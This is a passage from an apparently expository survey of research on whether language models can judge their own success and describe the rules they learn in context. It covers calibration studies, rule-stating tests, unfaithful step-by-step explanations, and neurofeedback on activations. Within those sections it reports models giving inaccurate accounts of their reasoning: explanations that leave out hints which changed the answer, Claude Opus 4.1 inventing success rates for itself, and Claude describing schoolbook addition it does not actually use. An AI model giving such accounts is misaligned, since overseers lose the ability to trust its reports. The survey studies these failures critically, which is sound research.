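The prompt told the model that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more judicious in future. A model could follow this instruction by accepting fewer contracts after each loss, without forming any view of its own abilities. GPT-4.1 received the same instruction and hardly changed, so the instruction was not enough by itself. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing the results.

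From its results, a model could learn its overall failure rate, which would justify lower confidence in general. It could also learn which kinds of task it tends to fail, which would improve its AUROC. The order of successes and failures didn't help predict the next task, because the experiment used every pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so either kind was equally likely to follow any given sequence. The large changes were in general caution, which a model could learn from the failure rate alone. The failure rate was also easier to learn, because a model had seen at most eight results before the ninth contract, and eight Python tasks don't reveal much about which kinds are difficult.

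Even the failure rate was harder to learn than it looks, because a model saw results only for the contracts it accepted. With the middle cut-off in the table above, 69% of accepted contracts succeed, although only half of those offered are solvable. To estimate the true rate, the model would have to allow for the failures it avoided by declining. This may explain some of the overconfidence that remained in the more selective models, but it can't explain much in a model that accepts almost everything, since about half of its results are failures.

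The choice of tasks also makes it hard to tell whether a model learned about itself. Every contract came from one of the 464 tasks, out of an original 1,140, that all the models had solved or all had failed. The experiment left out the other 676, on which some models succeeded and others failed. A model could therefore do perfectly by judging how hard a task is for language models in general.

A useful control would take tasks on which two models have different strengths and show each model its own record in one condition and the other model's record in another. If both records changed a model's estimates of its own success in the same way, the model would probably be treating them as evidence about the tasks, or just becoming more cautious after reading about failures. If its own record helped it more in predicting its own results, it would have learned something specific to itself, though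 an outsider might learn the same thing from that record. Barkan and colleagues did not include this control. Researchers have applied similar logic by training predictors of correctness on other models' records, rather than by putting those records in a prompt.

In *Credence Calibration Game?*, Ke Fang, Tianyi Zhao and Lu Cheng (2025) put a summary of past successes and failures into the prompt to improve calibration. Barkan and colleagues describe this work as closely related to their own, which differs mainly in studying decisions and profits. A summary makes the failure rate especially easy to learn, so a gain in calibration would suggest that the model had learned which of its answers to trust only if it came with a matching gain in AUROC.

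The newest models in the contract experiment date from late 2025, so later models may learn better from their results. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) compared people with an older model, GPT-4, which first appeared in 2023, and did not test learning from feedback. When the questions changed from four-choice to open-ended, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 78%, but its average confidence fell only from 97% to 93%. People's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, and their confidence fell from 70% to 56%.

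### Doing a task without learning the result

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can tell that a task is going badly before anyone checks the result. They gave ten models 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a reported fault in existing software. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some code. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the fault, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. It received no verdict along the way, so it could base its estimates only on its own work and the output of its tools.

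For four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. A base rate can't explain this improvement, because it would raise or lower the estimates for every problem alike. The work on each problem evidently contained information about whether the model would succeed, and these models used some of it. But apart from any hidden reasoning, that work was all in the transcript, where an outside reader could have found the same evidence.

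The Claude Sonnet models, which had been among the best at learning from their contract results, became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. They gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve, but they also gained it slowly on problems they went on to fail. Several of them recovered much of their discrimination when they reviewed the submitted solution. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the task itself, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, which Barkan and colleagues had not expected.

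*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in three games. In the first, players guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. In the second, they answered 22 trivia questions about whether a figure was above or below a given number. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had better grades than another. Players predicted their scores before the main part of each game and estimated them again afterwards. The average error in the table is the average distance between a player's estimate and actual score, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

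| Game and player | Correct answers | Forecast before | Estimate after | Average error before | Average error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketches: people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia: people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
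| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University: people | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| University: ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| University: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
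| University: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| University: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

The most extreme case was Gemini in the sketching game, where it guessed fewer than one sketch in 20 correctly, yet its estimate of its score rose from about 10 before the game to more than 14 afterwards. ChatGPT forecast its score in that game more accurately than people did, but judged it less accurately afterwards. Claude Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved in every game it played. People's estimates improved clearly in the sketching game, marginally in the university game and not at all in the trivia game, where people became underconfident.

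Cash and colleagues conclude that the models did not consistently learn from experience. They suggest that models lack the internal cues that people use, such as how easily an answer came to mind. But the main part of each game gave no feedback, and players saw correct answers only in a short practice round of three to five items, before making either estimate. The games therefore tested whether doing a task improves self-assessment, which is a different ability from learning from a record of failures. If a chatbot's confidence ratings for individual answers were already too high, it could also have produced a high estimate by adding them up. Cash and colleagues also warn that repeated runs of one chatbot are not as independent as answers from different people.

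Confidence in individual answers was sometimes more informative than the totals. In the sketching game, ChatGPT's confidence separated right from wrong guesses almost as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79. However, its average confidence for each word correlated at 0.88 with people's, so both may have been responding mainly to how clear the drawings were. In the trivia game, people's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 0.65. The questions people found hard were not reliably the ones the models found hard, so Sonnet was probably using more than a sense of what people know. But most pairs of models tended to miss the same questions, so Sonnet might still have been judging how hard the questions were for language models in general.

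Overconfidence can also grow as a model debates an opponent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave three speeches and privately rated its chance of winning after each one. The average rating rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with ratings of at least 75%.

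Since only one side can win, well-calibrated ratings would average 50% across the two sides at every stage. A debater can reasonably become more confident when its opponent argues badly, but across many debates the losing sides' ratings should fall enough to balance this. Each model rated its chances after giving its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, which could have made its side look stronger and raised ratings overall. This is less likely to explain why ratings increased during the debates, because the model had seen one speech from its own side and none from its opponent at the first rating, compared with three and two at the last.

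When models debated copies of themselves and were told their opponent was equally capable, their ratings still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Prasad and Nguyen then told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average rating started at 50.0%, which suggests that the models could use a base rate they were given, but it rose to 57.1% by the end. Ratings rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why their opponent might win.

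These debates can't be used to measure discrimination, because Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably establish who had won. AI judges disagreed with one another, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. The models also never learned the results, so the debates don't show whether a record of losses would have corrected their confidence.

### Inferring confidence from choices

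Models learn from human text how confident people tend to sound about a given kind of question, so a model's confidence rating may be an imitation of theirs. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided ratings by adapting a method from animal research that lets an animal skip trials when it is uncertain. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible.

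The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions. In Ackerman's example, it shows the model's own answers without marking which were right, and for the teammate it shows only whether each answer was right. The model can therefore learn the teammate's success rate but not its own. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, which is in-context learning about another agent's success rate. Ackerman did not compare the teammate's record with the same record presented as the model's own, so the teammate's record is not a control.

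Each model had answered all the questions beforehand, so Ackerman could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. Ackerman used multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model might delegate a question just because it looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-letter characters, as well as other information supplied with the questions, such as human difficulty ratings for GPQA. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

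After these controls, many models' decisions were still somewhat related to whether they had answered correctly before. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was about 0.3. A partial correlation measures the relation that remains after removing what the controls can predict. At 0.3, the two measures share about 9% of the remaining variation (0.3 squared). Few models showed the effect on all four question sets, but it was generally stronger in newer models.

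Earlier correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. For models that report token probabilities, Ackerman also used the entropy of their earlier answers, which is high when the probability is spread over several options. Its partial correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which means it explained about a quarter of the remaining variation. Decisions to delegate also followed this entropy more closely than simple confidence ratings usually did, and depended less on how hard the questions looked. This is some evidence that a model's choices can reveal more about its internal uncertainty than its ratings do.

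The visible features of a question still had a large influence on delegation, often predicting it as well as the model's earlier correctness or entropy did, and sometimes better. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance, so the model was delegating questions that it was relatively good at. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for its team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

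The reasons models gave could also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, although the game didn't require it to. It kept fairly good track of the teammate's success rate but invented figures for its own, of which the prompt contained no record. It justified delegating one question by claiming to have answered 22% of the earlier questions correctly, and justified keeping another by claiming 64%.

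A simple first-order process could also produce some of these results. In the main version of the game, the model's next token can be either one of the possible answers or the option to delegate. If one answer is clearly the best, it is more probable than delegating. If several answers are about equally likely, they split the probability, and delegating can become the most probable option without any separate process that assesses the model's confidence. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and gave its answer later. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested, so this split in probability doesn't explain all of it.

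The controls can remove only the cues that Ackerman measured, and a question that is easy for graduates may be hard for language models. Other models' accuracy on the same questions would be a stronger control for how hard the questions are for language models. A model may also have learned during training that it is bad at certain kinds of question. That would be knowledge about itself, but it would not require the model to monitor its current processing.

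Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question it has answered before and tells it, sometimes falsely, that its earlier answer was wrong. The prompt doesn't show that answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said to be sure of choosing a different one. Because any change in wording can alter a model's answer, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version that told the model its earlier response had been lost.

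The score is the increase in the share of answers a model changes, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is (50 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.375. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also get a positive score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models that report token probabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both multiple-choice sets. They did better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong, tended to switch to their second choice, and showed no increase in entropy. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, when GPT-4.1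 changed its answer, it moved to its original second choice 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on the factual questions. A random choice among the other three options would give 33%.

Self-prediction could explain this pattern, but a model might also treat the message as information about the question. If someone has answered a question incorrectly, the most tempting option is more likely to be wrong, so the second most plausible option becomes a better choice. This inference would work equally well if the wrong answer had come from someone else. Ackerman's three checks don't rule it out, because a model reasoning this way would move to its second choice without random guessing or added noise. A version of the game that attributed the wrong answer to another respondent would help separate the two explanations.

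The models also changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain. A person who avoids an old answer by first predicting it should do so most easily when they had been sure of it, because such answers are easier to predict. Ackerman therefore suggests that if these models do simulate their own answers, they do it differently from people.

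## Whether models can state the rule they learned from examples

Confidence ratings and decisions to delegate concern how well a model will do on a task. To test whether a model can also describe what it has learned, researchers show it labelled examples, check that it labels new cases correctly, and then ask it to state the rule. People sometimes fail this kind of test because they can learn a rule implicitly, without being able to put it into words. A model that passes may be reporting on its own processing, or it may only be inferring the rule by re-reading the examples in its prompt.

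### Simple rules for strings of words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced a dataset called ArticulateRules to test whether models can state the rules they learn from examples. It has 29 kinds of rule, such as whether a text contains a certain word, starts with it, or has its words in alphabetical order. A typical input is a string of five lower-case words or digits, labelled "True" if it fits the rule and "False" if it doesn't. The prompt describes the pattern as very simple and explainable in plain English, then gives 64 labelled examples.

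In one task, the rule is that the input contains the word "card". The table shows four examples from the prompt and, in the last row, the new input the model has to label. The three columns on the right give the labels three different rules would produce.

| Input | Correct label | Contains the word "card" | Contains the letters c-a-r-d in a row | Has five words, one of them "card" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
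| stick iron card differ foot | True | True | True | True |
| job play indicate fair few | False | False | False | False |
| simple famous carte run truck | False | False | False | False |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False | False | True | False |
| felt card continent (new) | True | True | True | False |

If the prompt contained only ordinary strings of five words, a model could label nearly all of them correctly by looking for the letters c-a-r-d. The example with "cardinal" shows this is not the rule. Half the examples in each prompt include such alterations, which can be misspellings, capitals, translations or extra spaces, among others. Sherburn and colleagues also tested the models on new inputs with a kind of alteration absent from the examples. The new input in the table has three words instead of five, so a model that had learned the rule in the last column would label it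 wrongly.

The prompt for this task also includes a sentence stating that the input contains the word "card", labelled "False". Most readers would label it "True". The label presumably comes from a program that compares whole strings between spaces, which would miss "card" here because the quotation marks and full stop are attached to it. A model that matched every label would therefore be following a slightly stricter rule than the English one that counts as the correct answer.

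Sherburn and colleagues first tested how models label unfamiliar inputs, because checking a model's explanation of its behaviour requires knowing how it behaves. Suppose a model labels "cardinal unit many allow stand" as "True" and then states that the input must contain the word "card". That is the correct rule for the task, but the model didn't follow it when labelling this input. They call an explanation faithful only if it accurately describes the model's own labels on a wide range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that even perfect labels can't prove that a model uses the intended rule. A model that checked for either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk" would seem to check only for "lizard" until someone tested it on an input containing "zyrpluk".

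Each model was tested on the three rules for which it had labelled ordinary inputs most accurately, so the rules could differ between models. The model either picked the rule from two options or stated it in its own words. People or GPT-4 scored the free-form answers by their meaning, and GPT-4 agreed with human scoring on about 95% of the 78 answers checked. An unexpected rule also counted as correct if it described the model's labels on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

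| Model | Labels right, ordinary inputs | Labels right, altered inputs | Right rule picked from two | Right rule stated freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

Curie, Babbage and Ada are smaller versions of GPT-3. With 32 problems for each of three rules, the free-form scores correspond to 69 correct answers out of 96 for GPT-4 and 7 for GPT-3. GPT-3 labelled inputs almost as well as GPT-4, so a failure to learn the tasks can't explain much of this gap. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better partly because it was trained to follow instructions, unlike the GPT-3 models in this test. The researchers finished most of the work by June 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

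Sherburn and colleagues also read 200 of the 480 free-form answers. Every answer was either the expected rule or a rule that the examples contradicted, and no model stated an unexpected rule that matched its own behaviour. Such an answer would have been much better evidence of self-knowledge, because a reader of the examples would have had no reason to give it. However, it was unlikely with the rules selected, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 already followed them closely.

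GPT-3 followed only a few of the 29 rules reliably, so Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned it, which changed its weights. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly for ten rules, but never stated the rule correctly in 200 attempts. They next trained it on correct explanations of nine of these rules at a time and tested it on the tenth. It still scored zero on seven of the ten. Its answers often included the right word but gave the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was that the input does not contain "suffix", it answered that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s".

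They suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may only have added something like a simple classifier on top of GPT-3's final activations, which the model would have no way to describe. In that case, GPT-3 would have failed because it lacked access to its own processing. But the prompt still contained 32 labelled examples, and Sherburn and colleagues had found that a person needs only 16 to work out any of the rules. So GPT-3 also failed to work out the rule from the examples in its prompt, which requires no access to its own processing. That failure alone could explain its score of zero, whether or not GPT-3 can monitor itself.

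### When the stated rule matches the labels but not the task

A model's stated rule can be wrong about the task and still describe what the model does. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) measured separately whether GPT-4's stated rules were correct and whether they matched its answers. They adapted an experiment in which people learn the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from examples. GPT-4 read 25 sets of one to five object descriptions, such as "medium blue rectangle". For each set, it stated a rule, labelled which objects were wudsy, and then saw the correct labels.

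The researchers turned GPT-4's stated rules into computer code to compare each one with both GPT-4's labels and the correct ones. They did this for all 34 rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small". GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of objects. On average, the stated rules fitted 90.1% of the labels GPT-4 had already seen, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 15 of the 34 cases (44.1%). When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4's final rule covered only small triangles and small rectangles, and fitted 70% of the labels it had seen.

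The contrast was greater for rules that compare objects within a set, such as "same shape as a yellow object". In a sample of these, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 95.5% of the time. But the stated rules fitted only 76.6% of the labels it had seen, and none of its final rules was equivalent to the true one.

GPT-4's statements therefore described its own labels better than the task, as one would expect from self-report. Loo and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the rule and the labels come from the same underlying representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same reply, so it could have applied the rule it had just written. The same problem affected the coding contracts, where models stated a chance of success just before deciding whether to accept.

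Stating a rule also seems to have changed how GPT-4 labelled objects. On the simpler rules, it labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of objects correctly when it gave only labels, and 93.4% when it also stated a rule. On the harder rules, the figures were 73.7% and 68.7%. A stated rule that fits 70% of the known labels would not explain nearly perfect labelling well. A stricter test would use the rules GPT-4 stated in one run to predict its labels in another run where it stated none.

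It is hard to compare GPT-4 with people here. In the original human experiment, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying. The researchers did not analyse these descriptions, so nobody knows whether people would have matched GPT-4's 44.1%.

Newer models have stated some simple rules from pictures. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) reports the rules GPT-5 gave for three tasks, each with a set of labelled image panels. For "one-red", it answered that a panel is true if it contains any red shape, and for "one-triangle", that a panel must contain at least one triangle. For "two-pair", it answered that the number of triangles must be even, which would hold for any panel made up of two pairs of matching shapes but doesn't mention the pairs. These answers show that GPT-5 could find a rule in the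 examples. Checking whether they also describe its behaviour would require comparing them with the labels GPT-5 itself gives to panels, as Loo and colleagues did for GPT-4.

### Learning without stating, and stating without learning

If a model states rules by consulting the process that makes its predictions, it should tend to state a rule correctly when it predicts correctly. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) tested whether these two abilities are correlated in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two Llama 2 models.

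In the simplest task, a model saw five input-output pairs from a function of the form *ax* + *b* and had to predict the output for a new input. In one example, the pairs included (4, 67) and (9, 167), and the new input was 15. Between these pairs, the output rises by 100 while the input rises by 5, so *a* is 20. Since 20 × 4 = 80 and the output for 4 is 67, *b* is −13. The output for 15 is therefore 20 × 15 − 13 = 287. Anyone who knows some algebra can find the rule this way from two pairs, without knowing how a model makes its predictions.

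The researchers used 40 functions with five test inputs each. In one condition, the models predicted outputs directly from the input-output pairs. In another, they proposed five possible functions, selected the best one and applied it. In a third, the prompt gave them the true function.

GPT-4-turbo was right 30% of the time when it predicted directly and 96% when it had the true function. Across the test cases, its guesses for *a* and *b* had correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 with the true values. The functions it finally selected were correct so consistently that the researchers couldn't calculate whether stating the rule correctly was correlated with predicting correctly. GPT-4-turbo could usually state the function even though most of its direct predictions were wrong, so its statements can't have been reports of a successful procedure behind those predictions. It more likely worked the function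 out from the pairs, as in the algebra above.

GPT-3.5-turbo's results varied enough for a comparison. The correlation between selecting the right function and making the right direct prediction was only 0.0013. One might expect a higher correlation even without self-monitoring, because if some functions were easier than others, a model would tend to succeed at both tasks on those.

The results were similar for an artificial language in which "lug" means blue, "dax" means green and "bluf" means that the preceding colour appears twice. GPT-4-turbo correctly defined "lug" 87% of the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo correctly defined "bluf" only 15% of the time. For both models, correctly stating what a word meant was mostly unrelated to correctly translating phrases that contained it. The two had a small positive relation in the third task, translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than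 200 speakers, though the models were poor at both parts of that task.

Liu, Neubig and Andreas conclude that similar-looking prompts may trigger very different learning mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues, who count following instructions as a kind of in-context learning, suggest that the mechanisms for different kinds may interact or interfere. If either view is right, a model's correct statement of a rule may not describe how it made its predictions. The four models are now old, though, and a current model may predict and state such simple functions without error. Researchers could then no longer use this method to tell whether the two abilities are connected.

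### Influences that explanations leave out

Examples can also affect a model's answers through patterns unrelated to the task. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, reordering the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote step-by-step explanations that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also tested other influences, such as a user suggesting an answer. Across all the influences, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the influence pointed to a wrong answer.

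This result closely resembles the stocking experiment, where the shoppers' reasons also left out position. A model could notice that every answer so far had been (A) without access to its own processing, because the pattern was visible in the prompt. To report that the pattern had changed its answer, it would also have needed to know, or guess correctly, what it would have chosen without the pattern.

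Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do better on tests of this kind. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares three of them with similar models that lack this training. One of its tests also hides a pattern in the examples. The prompt begins with easy questions in which a black square marks the correct option, then gives a harder question in which the square marks an option that may be wrong. If a model switches to the marked option, a second language model judges whether its response acknowledges that the square changed its answer, not just whether it mentions the square.

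Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the square in 3% of such cases, the highest rate among the models without reasoning training. Among the reasoning models, a Qwen model did so in 17%, DeepSeek-R1 in 25% and a Gemini model in 35%. The rates were higher when the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, at 47% to 68% for the reasoning models and no more than 13% for the others. But when a user simply questioned the model's first answer, almost no response from any model acknowledged that this was why the answer had changed.

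Some of the unacknowledged changes may not have been due to the hints, but this can't explain most of the omissions. Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as small differences in wording, while the hints usually made the reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time. For most types of hint, the reasoning models also did better than random acknowledgement would, so they weren't simply mentioning every hint they saw.

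The higher rates still don't require self-monitoring. A reasoning model that acknowledges the square usually does so before it answers. It may write that its own calculation supports (A) but the marked option is (C), and then choose (C). This written comparison is part of how the model reaches its answer, so the text shows the square's influence. That makes the explanation more useful to a reader, but the model could have produced it by treating the square as one more piece of evidence about the question.

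An explanation can also predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum, while a parallel route worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

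Claude did not learn addition from examples in the prompt, so this is not a case of in-context learning, but it does show a limit of the test that Sherburn and colleagues used. The school method gives the right answer to every sum, including 95 for this one. If a model always adds correctly, a description of that method will therefore match its behaviour on every input, familiar or not. Only an examination of the model's internal steps could show that the description is false. Claude may have taken the question as a request to explain addition, in which case it misunderstood the question rather than its own processing. Even then, it gave the textbook explanation, which is no evidence of self-knowledge.

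### When the problem may be the wording

Failure to state a rule is not good evidence against self-monitoring either, because a model might have the relevant information and not express it. On ArticulateRules, GPT-4 picked the right rule from two options every time but stated it correctly without options only 72% of the time, so it may sometimes have failed only at putting the rule into words. But Sherburn and colleagues note that a model could also pick the option that most resembles the inputs.

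The fine-tuned GPT-3 scored far below chance on two negatively worded rules. When the correct option was that the input does not start with a certain word, the model chose it only 8% of the time, although guessing would have given 50%. For the rule that the input does not contain a certain word, the figure was 17%. A general preference for positively worded options would explain these scores. After Sherburn and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions about other rules, the scores rose to 73% and 92%. The training may have taught it to use information it already had, or to read the examples better.

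Training can also discourage a model from mentioning an influence. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a separate network that scores whole responses. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the hint. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that concealed the influence higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. A model trained on such ratings could learn to leave out an influence even if it had registered it. But the models without reasoning training did not improve significantly when Chua and Evans instructed them to include all relevant factors in their reasoning. So if training had taught these models to omit the hints, the instruction was not enough to reverse it.

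### A control for re-reading

To tell whether a model is reporting on itself or re-reading the examples, an experimenter needs cases where the examples don't settle what the model will do. The "card" task would work if the prompt left out "cardinal" and similar words, because both the word rule and the letter rule would then fit every example. The experimenter could learn which rule the model follows by asking it to label "cardinal unit many allow stand", and ask for the rule in a separate run so that the model couldn't infer it from its own label.

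Suppose that, over 100 such prompts, a model follows the word rule in 60 and the letter rule in 40. An outsider who sees only the examples could be right 60 times by always guessing the word rule. The model's own statements would therefore not be evidence of self-knowledge if they were also right 60 times. If they were right 85 times, the model would have to be using something that this outsider lacked. Another language model that had also seen how the first one labelled earlier ambiguous cases would be a better comparison, because it could learn the first model's habits.

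Even a clear advantage over this outsider would not rule out a first-order explanation. The model might settle on one reading of the examples, which could then determine both its labels and its statement of the rule. Loo and colleagues' common representation would work this way. The statement would be true of the model without the model needing a second process that observes the first.

A further control would change the rule inside the model without changing the prompt. A researcher could show a model examples of translation into French, add a function vector for a different task to its hidden states, and ask what rule it is following. An answer that named the added task could not have come from the examples. But the vector might just make words related to that task more likely, so the researcher should also ask what rule the examples demonstrate. If the model could distinguish its own altered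 behaviour from the rule in the examples, that would be much better evidence of monitoring than a correct answer on ArticulateRules.

Sherburn and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish introspection from a likely continuation of the prompt. They suggest that future work look for internal representations shared by labelling and explaining. Neither *An Incomplete Loop* nor the rule-stating experiment by Loo and colleagues compares a model's account of its own labels with an outsider's account of them. Other researchers have made re-reading the prompt less useful, either by fine-tuning a model and asking it to predict its own behaviour, or by computing the labels in the prompt from the model's own activations, as in the neurofeedback task.

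## Predicting labels computed from the model's own activations

In the rule-learning tests, the labels depended only on the text, so a model could work out the rule without any information about itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, instead computed each sentence's label from the model's activations for that sentence. They then tested whether the same model could predict the label of a new sentence from labelled examples in its prompt.

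The method comes from neuroscience, where neurofeedback helps people learn to influence their own brain activity. In one kind of study, a person looks at frightening pictures of spiders while researchers record her brain activity. A computer converts the recording into a fear score and shows it to her immediately. She tries to lower the score with any mental strategy she likes, such as imagining the spiders as lovely. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat neurofeedback as a way of measuring metacognition in language models that is separate from methods based on confidence.

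### From activations to labels

To label a sentence, Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, which gave one list of numbers. They then chose a direction, another list of the same length. They multiplied each number in the average by the matching number in the direction and added up the results to get the sentence's score, known as its projection onto that direction. The label is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 if it is below.

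Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a sentence has an average hidden state of (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), its score is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. A sentence with an average of (−1, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. With a threshold of 0, the first sentence gets label 1 and the second gets label 0. The table adds a third sentence and another direction.

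| Sentence | Average hidden state | Score on (0.6, 0.8) | Label | Score on (0.8, −0.6) | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| C | (1, −2) | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |

Both directions give sentences A and B the same labels but label sentence C differently, so C's label shows which direction the labels come from. All the labels in one prompt come from the same layer and direction, but the prompt doesn't specify either, so the model has to infer from the examples how to label a new sentence.

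Li and colleagues used the median score as the threshold, so about half the sentences got each label and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Their prompts look like a conversation in which the user keeps writing "Say something" and the assistant replies with a sentence and its label. They kept the user's message neutral because a request for something immoral, for example, could reveal what the labels measure. The instructions describe the label as a score for the activation of the model's "brain" as it speaks each sentence. The format presents the sentences as the model's own replies, but they come from a dataset.

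After the examples, the prompt gives a new sentence and stops where its label should be. The researchers count whichever next token the model gives more probability, "1" or "0", as its answer.

### Directions with and without a clear meaning

Li and colleagues sampled 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of things people do or intend, which human judges have marked as morally acceptable or not. They used 600 to find directions in the activations and the other 600 in the neurofeedback prompts. They tested seven chat models, four from the Llama 3 series with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three from the Qwen 2.5 series with 1 to 7 billion.

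One direction at each layer consists of the weights from logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Each sentence's label depends on which side of a threshold the model's activations fall, so it can differ from the human judgement, although the two are correlated. If people judged an action wrong but the activations fall on the acceptable side, the sentence gets the label that most acceptable actions get.

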